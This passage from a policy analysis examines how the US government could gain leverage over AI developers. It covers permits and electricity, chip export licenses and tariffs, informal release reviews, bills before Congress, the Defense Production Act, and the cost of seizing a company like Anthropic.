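The developer would accept reviews for about three years to avoid the delay, but it would rather wait than accept them permanently. If it could use a site in another state after six months, the delay would cost only $750 million, and it would accept reviews for no more than about 20 months. It might also accept a permanent review and then challenge the condition in court once it had electricity.

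No federal official can currently delay all of a company's new sites, because many utilities, states and towns make those decisions. An official with that power would have far more leverage, since a developer that is short of computing power, as Anthropic was in the third quarter of 2026, loses revenue whenever a new site opens late.

Withholding electricity from new sites would also be a poor way to stop a particular model. The earlier estimate for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, more than most of the Claude models released in 2026 took, was about 70 million hours of work by one H100 chip. If the run lasts 100 days, or 2,400 hours, and each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts including its server and cooling, the developer needs

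*70 million chip-hours ÷ 2,400 hours ≈ 29,000 chips*

*29,000 chips × 1.4 kilowatts ≈ 41 megawatts.*

That is about 8% of the power of the Ohio data center. A leading developer already has much more computing than this, so it could use existing machines for training and serve fewer customers until it had more power. The calculation leaves out experiments, which also need computing, and a much larger run would be harder to fit into existing sites. But an electricity shortage would limit a developer's sales well before it kept the developer from training a model of this size.

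Often a company other than the AI developer applies for the permits. In Abilene, Texas, for example, the data center company Crusoe built the campus that serves OpenAI, and Oracle supplies the computing. Officials who wanted to influence OpenAI's models through permits would have to put a condition on Crusoe, which would then need Oracle and OpenAI to agree to it. Any of the three could decide that a different site would be easier.

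### On-site gas, other states and other countries

A company that cannot get a grid connection can generate its own electricity. Elon Musk's xAI opened its first data center in Memphis, Tennessee, within months, partly by bringing in gas turbines. It ran many of them without air permits, arguing that they were temporary. In July 2025, the county health department approved 15 permanent turbines despite residents' protests about air pollution. For a second data center in Memphis, xAI placed turbines nearby in Southaven, Mississippi, where a different agency handled air permits.

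A company that generates its own power from gas on site deals with a different set of officials. It no longer has to wait for the utility to build new lines, but it needs an air permit, a gas pipeline and turbines, and manufacturers have sold much of their turbine output for the next several years. On-site power also costs more than grid power in many places. Developers accept the extra cost because the revenue from opening months earlier can exceed it.

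Federal rules still apply to sites that combine their own generation with a grid connection. In December 2025, FERC found that PJM's rules let some large users with their own generators shift costs onto other customers. It ordered PJM to change those rules and offer new services, including limited grid access that PJM can interrupt (Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *FERC greenlights PJM co-located load framework in part* (2026)). A data center that never connects to the grid would avoid most of these requirements, but it would need more backup generators.

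Moving abroad is the only way around domestic limits that can increase the federal government's power over a company. A data center in Ohio does not need a federal license to install Nvidia's chips, but the Commerce Department controls exports of the most advanced chips to many countries. A developer that moved its computing to the Persian Gulf would avoid American zoning boards but would need an export license.

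The government has already used these licenses to win concessions. In May 2025, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) agreed to finance data centers in the United States at least as large as the ones it planned to build at home with American chips. In November, the Commerce Department allowed one company in the UAE and one in Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's top chips, on terms covering security and investment. Sending chips to close allies such as Norway and Britain has usually been easier because companies there could buy most chips without a license.

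### Selling export licenses to Nvidia

Chip exports to China are the clearest case of the government charging for its permission. In August 2025, President Trump offered to license Nvidia to sell its H20 chip to China in return for 15% of the revenue. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that month that the government had expressed an "expectation" of receiving the money but had not published a rule requiring it. Nvidia's revenue from H20 sales under those licenses was only about $60 million, so a 15% share would have been about $9 million.

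In December, Trump offered similar terms for the H200, a much more powerful chip, and raised the government's share to 25%. Officials used a tariff to collect the money. TSMC makes the chips for Nvidia in Taiwan, and the new export rules require an independent laboratory to test them in the United States before they go to China. Nvidia therefore has to import the chips first and pay a 25% duty.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the Commerce Department rule that set the export terms, also places conditions on how companies sell and use the chips. A seller must certify that exports will not delay orders from American customers. Its total shipments of a chip to China cannot exceed half its shipments of that chip to customers in the United States. The Chinese buyer must screen remote users, and the seller must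 list any who are connected with China, Russia, Iran or several other countries.

These conditions come closer to giving the government control than the payment does. They affect who can use advanced computing and whose orders Nvidia fills first, while the payment only makes the sale less profitable. They also have a much stronger legal basis, since Congress created export licenses to protect national security.

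The payment itself may be illegal. Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) identifies three possible problems:

- The export control law prohibits any fee "in connection with" a license application.
- The tariff law lets the president adjust imports that threaten national security, but these chips enter the country only because the government requires tests here.
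- The Constitution prohibits taxes on exports.

The administration can answer that the duty is an import tariff and that a company could avoid it by making the chips in the United States. The Congressional Research Service considers the outcome uncertain, partly because no court appears to have interpreted the ban on license fees. Dong (2026), who works for a legal advocacy group focused on the safety of science and technology, is much more confident that the payments are unlawful. In *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, Dong argues that the two-step arrangement only moves the fee from the licensing office to customs.

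Nvidia has little reason to sue, even if Dong is right. With a license, it keeps about 75% of the revenue. If it won in court, the government could then refuse the license, leaving Nvidia with none of that revenue. A condition without a clear legal basis can therefore last for years if the company bound by it prefers the deal to a lawsuit. Dong thinks others could sue, including rival chipmakers, American customers whose orders arrive late, and states that lose tax revenue. They would first have to convince a court that the arrangement harmed them.

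Similarly, a developer that quickly needed a federal lease for a data center might accept a legally doubtful review and never challenge it. But it would have to value the lease more than its freedom to release models. Most developers can build on private land instead, whereas Nvidia had no other lawful way to sell the H200 in China.

### The limits of the Nvidia deal

US permission to export AI chips to China was valuable only if China also let the chips in. By November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Several large Chinese internet companies had each received only about 10,000. US records released by a House committee list approvals for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips from December 2025 through May 2026, all marked "Approved,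 not shipped" (EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026)).

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. If customs officials valued the chips at their sale price, the duty was about $600 million, enough to pay for roughly two months of federal non-defense AI research. The sales cannot include all 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, because the average price would then be only $4,000, far less than an H200 costs. Nvidia may therefore have paid more duty in total.

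On November 17, Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company had stopped these shipments and had no current plans for more. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. The same week, the administration tightened controls to keep Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centers outside China, according to Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026).

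The deal raised money from a chipmaker but gave the government no say over what American developers train or release. It may have weakened the government's position in one respect, because officials who expect revenue from a license have a reason to approve it. A public stake in an AI company creates the same conflict of interest.

### A tariff that could reach American developers

The duty on Nvidia's exports could also give the government leverage at home. *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026), the presidential proclamation that imposed the duty, exempts chips for American data centers. The exemption is a form of financial support, like the tax write-offs for equipment, but the president can change it without a new law.

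The present tariff covers only a narrow range of chips, but the proclamation also describes a possible second phase with broader tariffs and relief for companies that invest in American chip production. Suppose that phase covered half of the $390 billion of equipment in the earlier estimate of US data center spending for 2026. A 25% duty would then cost the industry

*$390 billion × 50% × 25% ≈ $49 billion a year,*

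slightly more than the whole AI arsenal request. A cloud company buying $50 billion of the taxed chips a year would owe $12.5 billion, so it might give up a lot for an exemption. It could also require the developers that rent its computers to accept a release review, since losing the exemption would cost it far more than the review costs the developer in the earlier example.

This is a serious exception to step 3 of the erosion argument. It needs no appropriation, and the amounts are large enough to matter even to hyperscalers. It works through imports, so a company could not avoid it by moving from Ohio to Texas.

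Exempting companies that accept model reviews would be legally difficult because the tariff law covers threats from imports, which such reviews do not address. An exemption for companies that buy American-made chips does fit the law's purpose. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the president's tariffs under a separate emergency law, but it noted that the law behind the chip tariff does authorize duties. The tariff would also slow the construction that the administration has been trying to speed up, and companies might doubt that the administration would keep such a costly tariff for long.

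The Commerce Department has gained more direct power over AI models by requiring licenses for the models themselves. In June 2026, it ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic withdrew both models worldwide because it could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, according to *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026).

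## Legal orders, seizure and what they cost

The June 2026 license requirement for Anthropic's models cost the Commerce Department almost nothing to impose. Other legal orders can be very expensive, because the government has to pay for what it receives when it orders a company to supply something, and it owes the owners what the company is worth if it seizes the company. The table gives rough costs for late 2026.

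| Order | What the government pays for | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Review of all developers' new models before release | Staff and testing | $260 million a year |
| Supply of a tenth of Anthropic's services | The services, at the usual price | $6.8 billion a year |
| Seizure of Anthropic | The company, at market value | $1.6 trillion or more |

### Why rules cost the government little

When officials block a model, the company loses the sales and the government buys nothing. Suppose a regulator employs 400 people at $400,000 each, including overheads, and spends $100 million a year on computing for tests:

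*400 × $400,000 + $100 million = $260 million a year.*

These figures are guesses, but a regulator four times as large would cost only about as much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has a budget of around $1 billion and recovers most of it through fees on the companies it regulates. Congress could charge AI developers the same way.

Hiring would be harder than finding the money. People who can judge whether a new model is dangerous can earn far more at a developer than in government, so Congress would probably have to allow salaries above the normal federal limits. Without them, officials would have to trust the developer's own tests or block models on little evidence.

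When a regulator is short of staff, who is harmed by slow reviews depends on how the rule is worded. A slow review keeps a model off the market if the company needs approval before release, but lets the model through if the company may release it unless officials object.

### Approval without a law

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, asked for 30 days of government access to certain frontier models before release, down from 90 days in earlier drafts. The order expressly rejected mandatory licensing, according to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*.

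In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the administration was deciding which companies and agencies could use the newest models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made those choices themselves. A White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases.

The White House finalized a voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the result a "de facto" licensing system and noted that outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

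This gives the government partial control over releases without an appropriation. It is less clear how much of that control came from government pressure. Anthropic had already limited access to its Mythos model because of the hacking risk, so the companies may have agreed with some of the restrictions. They also had reason to fear formal orders, such as the June export license. Because the system is informal, a company can stop cooperating and a later president can abandon it.

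### The bills before Congress

As of early December 2026, Congress was considering three major bills that would put such powers into law, but none had passed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) found that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Bill | Who would test models | Main differences |
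|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding safety standards, limits on the pace of development, and liability when models harm third parties through unintended actions |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Independent organizations | Approval required before any release of an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Independent organizations | No binding federal safety standards |

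The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would give the government the most control. Its evaluators would test models before internal use and before release. The Commerce Department's AI testing center, CAISI, could limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow or how much it puts into training. It could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would allow it to ban fully automated AI research. Like the vetoes in a golden share, these powers can only restrain a company.

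Most of the act's measures would start 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in mid-2027, they would begin around the end of 2028, after developers had released several more generations of models. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, though. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes that authority as a way to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

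A narrower bill from July would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in some emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

The main obstacle to all these bills is the Senate's 60-vote threshold. Overriding a presidential veto would take two-thirds of both houses. The SAFE AI Act had one Republican sponsor in December. Companies also lobby over the details. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might even make it harder to stop a dangerous release. Step 6 of the erosion argument therefore relies partly on powers that Congress has not yet granted.

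### What the Defense Production Act allows

The Defense Production Act already lets the president order companies to supply goods and services. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) separates the act's well-established powers from its untested ones. Officials regularly use the act to move a defense order ahead of a company's other orders. The president can also make a company accept a contract and can allocate materials, services and facilities. The government used the allocation power to ration aluminum and copper during the Korean War but has seldom used it since.

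The government pays for what it orders. Federal rules forbid the company from charging the government more than it would charge for a comparable ordinary order, and the act protects the company from lawsuits by customers whose orders arrive late. A company that willfully refuses an order faces criminal penalties.

At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of revenue, an order for a tenth of its services would cost about $6.8 billion a year, twice what the government spends on non-defense AI research. Large supply orders therefore depend on appropriations, contrary to step 5. A small order costs little and still puts the government first in the queue, which is valuable when a developer is short of computing power.

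The Defense Production Act can also work as a subsidy. In October 2026, the administration turned to the act's funding to raise gasoline and diesel output, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*.

### Whether an order could change a model

Nobody knows whether the act could force a developer to change a model. When the Pentagon threatened Anthropic with it in February 2026, it could have been demanding either that Anthropic supply Claude without the two contractual limits on its use or that Anthropic retrain Claude to stop refusing certain tasks.

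On the first demand, the government could argue that Claude is the same product whatever the contract says. Anthropic could answer that it sells no unrestricted version, so the government would be ordering a new product. Companies may reject orders for items they don't supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks the allocation power, which lets the president set "conditions", slightly favors the government.

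Retraining looks much more like a new product. The government's best reply is that the act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology. But courts have been reluctant to find sweeping powers in ambiguous laws. In 2016, a federal judge in New York refused to make Apple help the FBI unlock an iPhone, although the government relied on a weaker law in that case. Anthropic could also argue that its training choices are speech, but the Supreme Court has not settled that question.

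Neither demand has a close precedent. An expert quoted in Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* said the government had never used the act to force a company to provide a product that the company considered unsafe. The government did not test this with Anthropic, because it chose the supply chain designation instead.

Even after a clear legal victory, the government would find it hard to enforce an order to retrain a model. Retraining takes skilled people, and officials would struggle to prove that reluctant researchers had done it badly on purpose. An order to deliver an existing model is much easier to enforce.

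The act's main powers may also expire. A stopgap funding law keeps them in force only until December 11, 2026, according to the American Subcontractors Association's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*. A few sections are permanent, as the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) explains, but the power to compel contracts is not. Congress has extended the act many times and will probably do so again. Lawmakers could use the renewal to settle whether the act covers changes to AI models.

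### Seizure and just compensation

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. Courts usually award market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. For a listed company, the share price gives a good first estimate.

Anthropic would cost the government about $1.57 trillion at the lower of its two December valuations. The cost could be closer to the higher valuation, nearly $2.2 trillion, because people who had been promised shares would also have claims. Amazon and Google alone would receive about $440 billion. If the Treasury borrowed $1.57 trillion at 4.5%, it would pay about $71 billion a year in interest, far more than the one-time request for the AI arsenal.

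Private investment has made nationalization much more expensive for the government without making regulation more expensive. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, so the price of seizing it rose by about $600 billion in seven months, while the cost of reviewing its models hardly changed.

Senator Sanders's plan to transfer half of each leading company's shares to the public could run into the same rule. If courts treated the transfer as a taking, the government would owe about $785 billion for half of Anthropic. It would owe nothing if courts accepted the transfer as a tax, but the companies would certainly challenge that classification.

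The president also needs legal authority to seize a company, even if he can pay. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Less than two months later, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. No law authorized the seizure, and Congress had rejected such a power in 1947. In a separate opinion, Justice William O. Douglas reasoned that only Congress can authorize a seizure because only Congress can pay for it.

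Congress let the Defense Production Act's power to requisition property lapse in 1953. The Military Selective Service Act still lets the president take over a plant if its owner refuses certain defense orders. That power would be awkward to use against a company whose main assets are software and staff, and which rents most of its computers.

### What a temporary takeover costs

The government might want control of a developer only during an emergency, which could cost much less than taking it over permanently. In May 1943, President Roosevelt seized most of the nation's coal mines to end a strike. The mines flew the American flag, but the companies' managers kept running them. The government returned Pewee Coal's mine in October, and the company sued for its losses.

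In 1951, the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the government had taken the mine and owed compensation. The award was $2,241.46, the part of the company's loss that came from a wage increase the government had approved.

An AI developer could claim much more. The Army took over a laundry in Omaha for most of World War II, and the owner lost its customers. In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court held that compensation should cover the lost value of that trade as well as the use of the building. Anthropic's customers could move to a rival within weeks, so even a short takeover might cost the government a large part of the company's full price.

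Officials could instead take a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that the model runs on. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution protects trade secrets as property, so the developer would probably have a claim to compensation. But because the developer would keep its own copy and could go on selling the model, the government might owe something closer to a license fee.

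### Whether earlier restrictions could lower the price

Suppose Congress gives officials the power to block releases, and investors respond by cutting Anthropic's value by 40%. A later seizure would cost about $940 billion instead of $1.57 trillion, if courts accepted the lower price.

Courts generally take existing laws into account when they value property, and they rarely make the government compensate owners for a regulation. The Supreme Court said in 1922 that a regulation that goes "too far" is a taking, which requires compensation. To decide whether one has, judges now weigh the owner's financial loss and reasonable expectations, and the kind of government action. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the Court let the government ban sales of eagle feathers that traders already owned, without compensating them. A ban on one finished AI model is fairly similar, though a developer that could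 no longer sell anything would have a stronger claim to compensation.

A company's claim to compensation also depends on the law in force when it acted. In the Monsanto case, the company could claim compensation for research data it gave a federal agency while the law promised secrecy, but not for data it submitted after Congress changed the terms. A developer that starts training a model after Congress has passed a review law would likewise find it hard to argue that it expected to be free of review.

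But the government cannot drive down the value of property in order to pay less for it. In *United States v. Virginia Electric & Power Co.* (1961), the Supreme Court said that courts setting compensation must disregard any fall in value caused by the prospect of the taking. A safety law that had covered every developer for years would probably count toward a lower price, but an order against one company a month before officials seized it probably would not. Judges would look at what officials had said about their reasons, as they did in the Anthropic dispute.

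A financial collapse would more reliably lower the price of seizing a developer. After the AIG rescue, a large shareholder sued over the 79.9% of the company that the government had demanded. In 2015, a judge found that the Federal Reserve had exceeded its powers but awarded no damages, because the shares would have been worthless in a bankruptcy. An appeals court later threw out the claim on other grounds. The judge's reasoning suggests that the government might owe the shareholders of a failing AI developer very little.

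Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, who write about technology and public policy, argue that the United States should consider nationalizing OpenAI and Anthropic if the companies prove commercially unviable, according to InternetUA's *Якщо “бульбашка” ШІ лусне* (2026). They think the laboratories would still be valuable to the public.

### Running a developer after seizing it

Researchers could leave after a seizure as easily as after a rescue. Those who own shares would also have less reason to stay, because the seizure would turn their shares into cash. If they joined a rival, the government would have paid for value the company no longer had.

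The government would also take on the developer's computing bills, and Congress would have to keep paying them if customers left. Other leading developers would continue to train and release models unless the government seized them too. Anthropic and OpenAI together would cost about $2.8 trillion, and Google DeepMind's parent company is worth more than either of them.

A lawsuit might end an unlawful seizure before the government had achieved anything. The steel companies, for example, got their mills back in under two months. Disputes over compensation take much longer, and Pewee Coal waited almost eight years for its $2,241.

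A seizure would also worry investors in other developers, mainly if they expected the government to underpay. Suppose they see a 5% chance each year that it will seize a company and pay only half its value. They would expect to lose

*5% × 50% = 2.5% of their investment a year.*

Companies would want an extra $15 billion a year in returns on the roughly $600 billion they were projected to spend in the United States in 2026. Full compensation would remove most of that cost, which is one reason a government that wants private investment to continue might pay generously.

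### The case for and against expecting nationalization

Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, warned in early 2026 that AI companies would provoke nationalization if they eliminated white-collar jobs and refused to help the military. Wilkins, in *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*, also quotes Sam Altman as saying "it might be better" if building human-level AI were a government project, though he added that this didn't seem "super likely on the current trajectory". Both men run companies with a stake in the outcome, so their remarks are partly lobbying.

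The best reason to expect a government takeover of AI developers is that AI may become too important to national security for any government to leave in private hands. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, expect governments to become more involved as AI gains military and economic importance, and they have seen no credible account of how light regulation could last. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants the world to be able to halt AI development, and they oppose a US national project because it could lead to an arms race or let a small group seize power. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, wants public ownership now, comparing AI to a weapon of mass destruction and arguing that it should not belong to a few rich men.

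The government can become more involved without owning a developer. Officials can delay a model by issuing a rule, for a tiny fraction of what it would cost to buy the developer, and they can usually buy a model for military use. Seizure would help only if the government wanted a developer to do something it refused to do at any price, and even then the staff would have to cooperate. None of the three main bills in Congress proposes seizure. President Trump's plan for public stakes relies on voluntary transfers, although Masnick (2026), in *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism*, already calls it nationalization.

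History modestly supports the skeptics. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a commentary by Adam Thierer, points out that every major technological revolution brings calls for political control or even public ownership. The United States has seldom acted on them. One exception was the telephone network, which the government took over in August 1918 with authority from Congress and returned to its owners a year later.

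That precedent suggests how the government could seize an AI developer. Congress might authorize a temporary takeover during a war or after an AI disaster, especially if a market crash had already wiped out most of the shareholders' value. Without such an emergency, a permanent takeover of a healthy developer looks unlikely, because Congress would have to pay more than a trillion dollars for the company when it could restrict the company's releases for a few hundred million a year.

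## Whether investment already made strengthens the state or the companies

Restricting a developer's releases costs the Treasury very little, but officials could still suffer politically if companies responded by investing less. Political economists have disagreed about whether large private investments increase or reduce a government's power. Raymond Vernon, an economist at Harvard, argued that investors lose bargaining power once they have built something they cannot move. Charles Lindblom, a political scientist at Yale, argued that governments defer to business because they depend on its willingness to keep investing.

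Vernon and Lindblom wrote decades before the AI boom, so applying their theories to data centers, chips and models is an inference. In *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, which is about governments and AI developers, Singh and Reuel reject the idea that one side's gain must be the other's loss, and describe ways in which each can increase or reduce the other's power. Vernon and Lindblom could therefore both be right, but about different assets.

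### Vernon's obsolescing bargain

Vernon introduced the "obsolescing bargain" between multinational companies and host governments in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), and *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) sets out its steps. At first the company is in the stronger position because it can invest elsewhere and has skills the government lacks, so the government offers good terms to attract it. Once the company has built a mine, it can't move it, and officials can hold the investment hostage. The original terms start to look too generous if the mine is very profitable, and local firms may learn to do the same work. The government then asks for more, starting with higher taxes and sometimes ending with expropriation. In his last book, Vernon summed up governments' attitude at this stage as "What have you done for me lately?" (quoted in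 Eden, *The realist adjusts the sails*, 2000).

Governments nationalized many foreign-owned mines and oil fields in the early 1970s, as Vernon would have expected. But even in mining and oil, the results varied. Chile nationalized two American copper companies in 1971. Kennecott, which had built alliances inside and outside Chile, received nearly full compensation, while Anaconda, which had no allies there, received none. In Canada, foreign oil companies defeated a national energy program by enlisting the US government, moving their drilling rigs out of the country and canceling new investments.

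The theory fit manufacturing less well. Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, concluded that where technology keeps changing, the bargain shifts very slowly and companies may even gain power. Eden and colleagues explain that a company can keep a government dependent by continually bringing in new investment and technology. Other defenses they list include spreading factories across several countries and giving the government a part in the business. OpenAI's suggestion of a 5% public stake resembles the last of these, although the company presented it as a way to share the gains from AI.

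Vernon described foreign companies, whereas the leading AI companies are American. *Obsolescence of the obsolescing bargain* argues that investment treaties now protect foreign investors when a government wants to renegotiate. An American company in Ohio has no such treaty protection but can rely on the Constitution and the courts. It also remains subject to American law if it builds its next data center abroad, whereas a foreign mining company that left Chile no longer had to worry about Chilean law.

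### Lindblom's privileged position of business

Lindblom made his argument in *Politics and Markets* (1977) and again in "The Market as Prison" (1982, reprinted in Ferguson and Rogers's anthology *The Political Economy*). He began by noting that market societies leave some of their most important public tasks, such as organizing work and accumulating capital, to business people. Governments cannot order business people to invest, so they have to induce them. If a new tax or pollution rule makes a project less profitable, the company may drop it. People then lose jobs, and voters remove the officials in power.

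Managers need no threats or conspiracy to punish the rest of society. They do it by "simply minding one's own business", as Lindblom put it, and the prospect of a reform can be enough to trigger it. His example was a chemical plant in his town whose fumes irritated people's eyes. The town and the state were reluctant to act because the plant might move to another state. Farrelly (2007), in *Lindblom on The Market As Prison*, adds that companies can also leave the country, which changes what a government has to offer them to stay.

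Lindblom did not think business always wins. "Change is repressed, not wholly stopped," he wrote. Companies exaggerate the harm that rules will do, and they adapt to many of those rules. Governments also pair new rules with benefits, such as tax breaks or loan guarantees, to keep investment attractive.

This gives federal money a use that the erosion argument overlooks. If Congress required release reviews by law, it would not need to pay companies to agree to them, but it could offset part of the cost so that they kept building. The amount would depend on the cost of the rule to the companies, not on their total capital expenditure.

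### A data center before and after construction

An invented example shows how a company's position changes. A data center costs $10 billion, with $3.5 billion going to the building and grid connection and $6.5 billion to chips. The building lasts 12 years, but the company has to replace the chips after six, again for $6.5 billion. The site earns $2 billion a year after running costs. The company could sell new chips elsewhere for $5 billion, but it cannot move the building, and any buyer of the site would face the same government conditions. The example leaves out interest, which would lower all the results without changing their order.

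| Moment | Calculation | Highest yearly cost the company would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Before construction | (12 × $2 billion − $3.5 billion − 2 × $6.5 billion) ÷ 12 | about $625 million |
| Just after opening | (6 × $2 billion − $5 billion) ÷ 6 | about $1.17 billion |
| When the chips need replacing | (6 × $2 billion − $6.5 billion) ÷ 6 | about $920 million |

Suppose that after a company opens a data center, the state imposes a condition that costs it $1 billion a year. The company would never have built the data center on those terms, but it accepts them because the money is already spent. When the chips wear out after six years, it leaves instead of replacing them. In this case, the investment does give the government leverage, as Vernon argued, but only until the company has to buy new chips.

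In the sixth year, the company would still accept a higher cost than it would have at the start, because it no longer has to pay for a building or wait years for a grid connection. It would be especially reluctant to give up a working connection while other companies are queuing for one.

Six years may be too long for the chips, which can become outdated well before they stop working. If each dollar buys 30% more computing speed every year, as Berg and Ho assumed, new chips will offer almost three times as much speed per dollar after four years. An owner that stops buying them will still have a working data center but find it harder and harder to compete on price.

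A company that foresees the $1 billion condition will not build. A government that wants data centers therefore has to convince investors that it won't change the terms later, and breaking that promise at one site would discourage investors in future sites. Most of the planned investment is still to come. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, an economist at Columbia University, projects that the buildout will total $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, according to Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026). Spending of about $420 billion in 2025 and $840 billion in 2026 would be about 12% of that. The three estimates don't cover exactly the same spending, but they suggest that a government that imposed worse terms on existing sites would put a much larger amount of future investment at risk.

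Taxing data centers would also put pressure on their owners rather than on AI developers, who mostly rent them. A state could raise a good deal of money by taxing the electricity data centers use, but it would struggle to use that tax to influence a tenant's models.

### How much the economy depends on AI investment

Lindblom's argument depends on how badly an investment strike, even an unintended one, would hurt. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate what the economy would look like without the data center boom. Furman chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers. The extra spending had reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026, but he assumed that three-quarters of it went to imports, mostly computers. Imports do not add to GDP:

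*1.3% × 25% ≈ 0.3% of GDP.*

The full simulation gave a similar figure for the buildout alone, along with a fall of 0.1 percentage point in unemployment. The rise in AI shares adds to this because people spend more when their investments grow. Bivens, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute, names the same two channels, investment and stock wealth. Furman estimates that together they raise GDP by about 0.6%, or roughly $200 billion a year, and lower unemployment by 0.3 points, or about half a million people.

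If the boom ended and the stock gains vanished, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the next year and a quarter point lower the year after, but there would be "nothing resembling a recession". The slowdown would be limited partly because the boom has pushed up interest rates. Without it, the Fed could lower them, which would help housing and other industries.

So the punishment Lindblom described would hurt, but a determined government could survive it. But the estimate may be too low. In *What If?*, the page that presents his simulations, Furman warns that the Fed's model tends to show small responses to shocks and handles the financial system poorly. That weakness is serious here because companies are funding a growing share of the buildout with debt whose structure hides the risk, according to Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026). If falling investment caused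 lenders to fail, it would do more damage than the model can show.

These figures also describe the loss of the entire boom. The 60-day release review in the earlier examples would cost a developer $450 million a year, less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. Companies would have little reason to stop building over that, but they would have more reason to stop if a law held back new models for years.

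The jobs created by AI investment are more concentrated than its contribution to GDP. Goldman Sachs estimates that construction employment tied to data centers is 319,000 jobs above trend, Fortune reported in December 2026. If data center construction slowed, those workers would have trouble finding similar jobs, since Furman calculates that spending on nonresidential construction other than data centers and power fell 13% in a year. Building unions and contractors therefore have good reason to oppose anything that slows data centers.

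Construction workers' interest in a particular site mostly ends when it opens. Neel Kashkari, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, has pointed out that data centers take a lot of money to build but few workers to run, according to Oman Observer's *There are two economies*. A town loses the construction jobs at about the time the company can no longer go elsewhere. This supports Vernon's argument at the local level, though the town may still depend on the property tax.

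Jobs in the rest of the economy do not yet depend much on AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a study by Federal Reserve staff, found that AI had small effects on employment and productivity, and that most firms used it lightly or not at all. But use was growing rapidly. If businesses come to rely on a few models every day, a developer could do more harm by suspending service than by canceling a construction project.

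### Whether officials have held back

Reuters attributed the sharp fall in technology shares on November 5 partly to fear that the Democrats' midterm victory would lead to limits on data centers and slow their construction. This resembles Lindblom's claim that the expectation of reform is enough to bring punishment, though investors were also worried about financing and returns. The sell-off did not end the push for regulation. Three major bills to regulate frontier AI were still before Congress a month later, although sponsoring a bill is far easier for members than passing one.

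California is a clearer case of exit being used as an argument. In August 2024, OpenAI opposed a state safety bill, SB 1047, partly because it said the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the next month. He noted in his veto message that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but his main objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. This sequence fits Lindblom's phrase "repressed, not wholly stopped" quite well, though nobody can say how much the fear of losing companies contributed.

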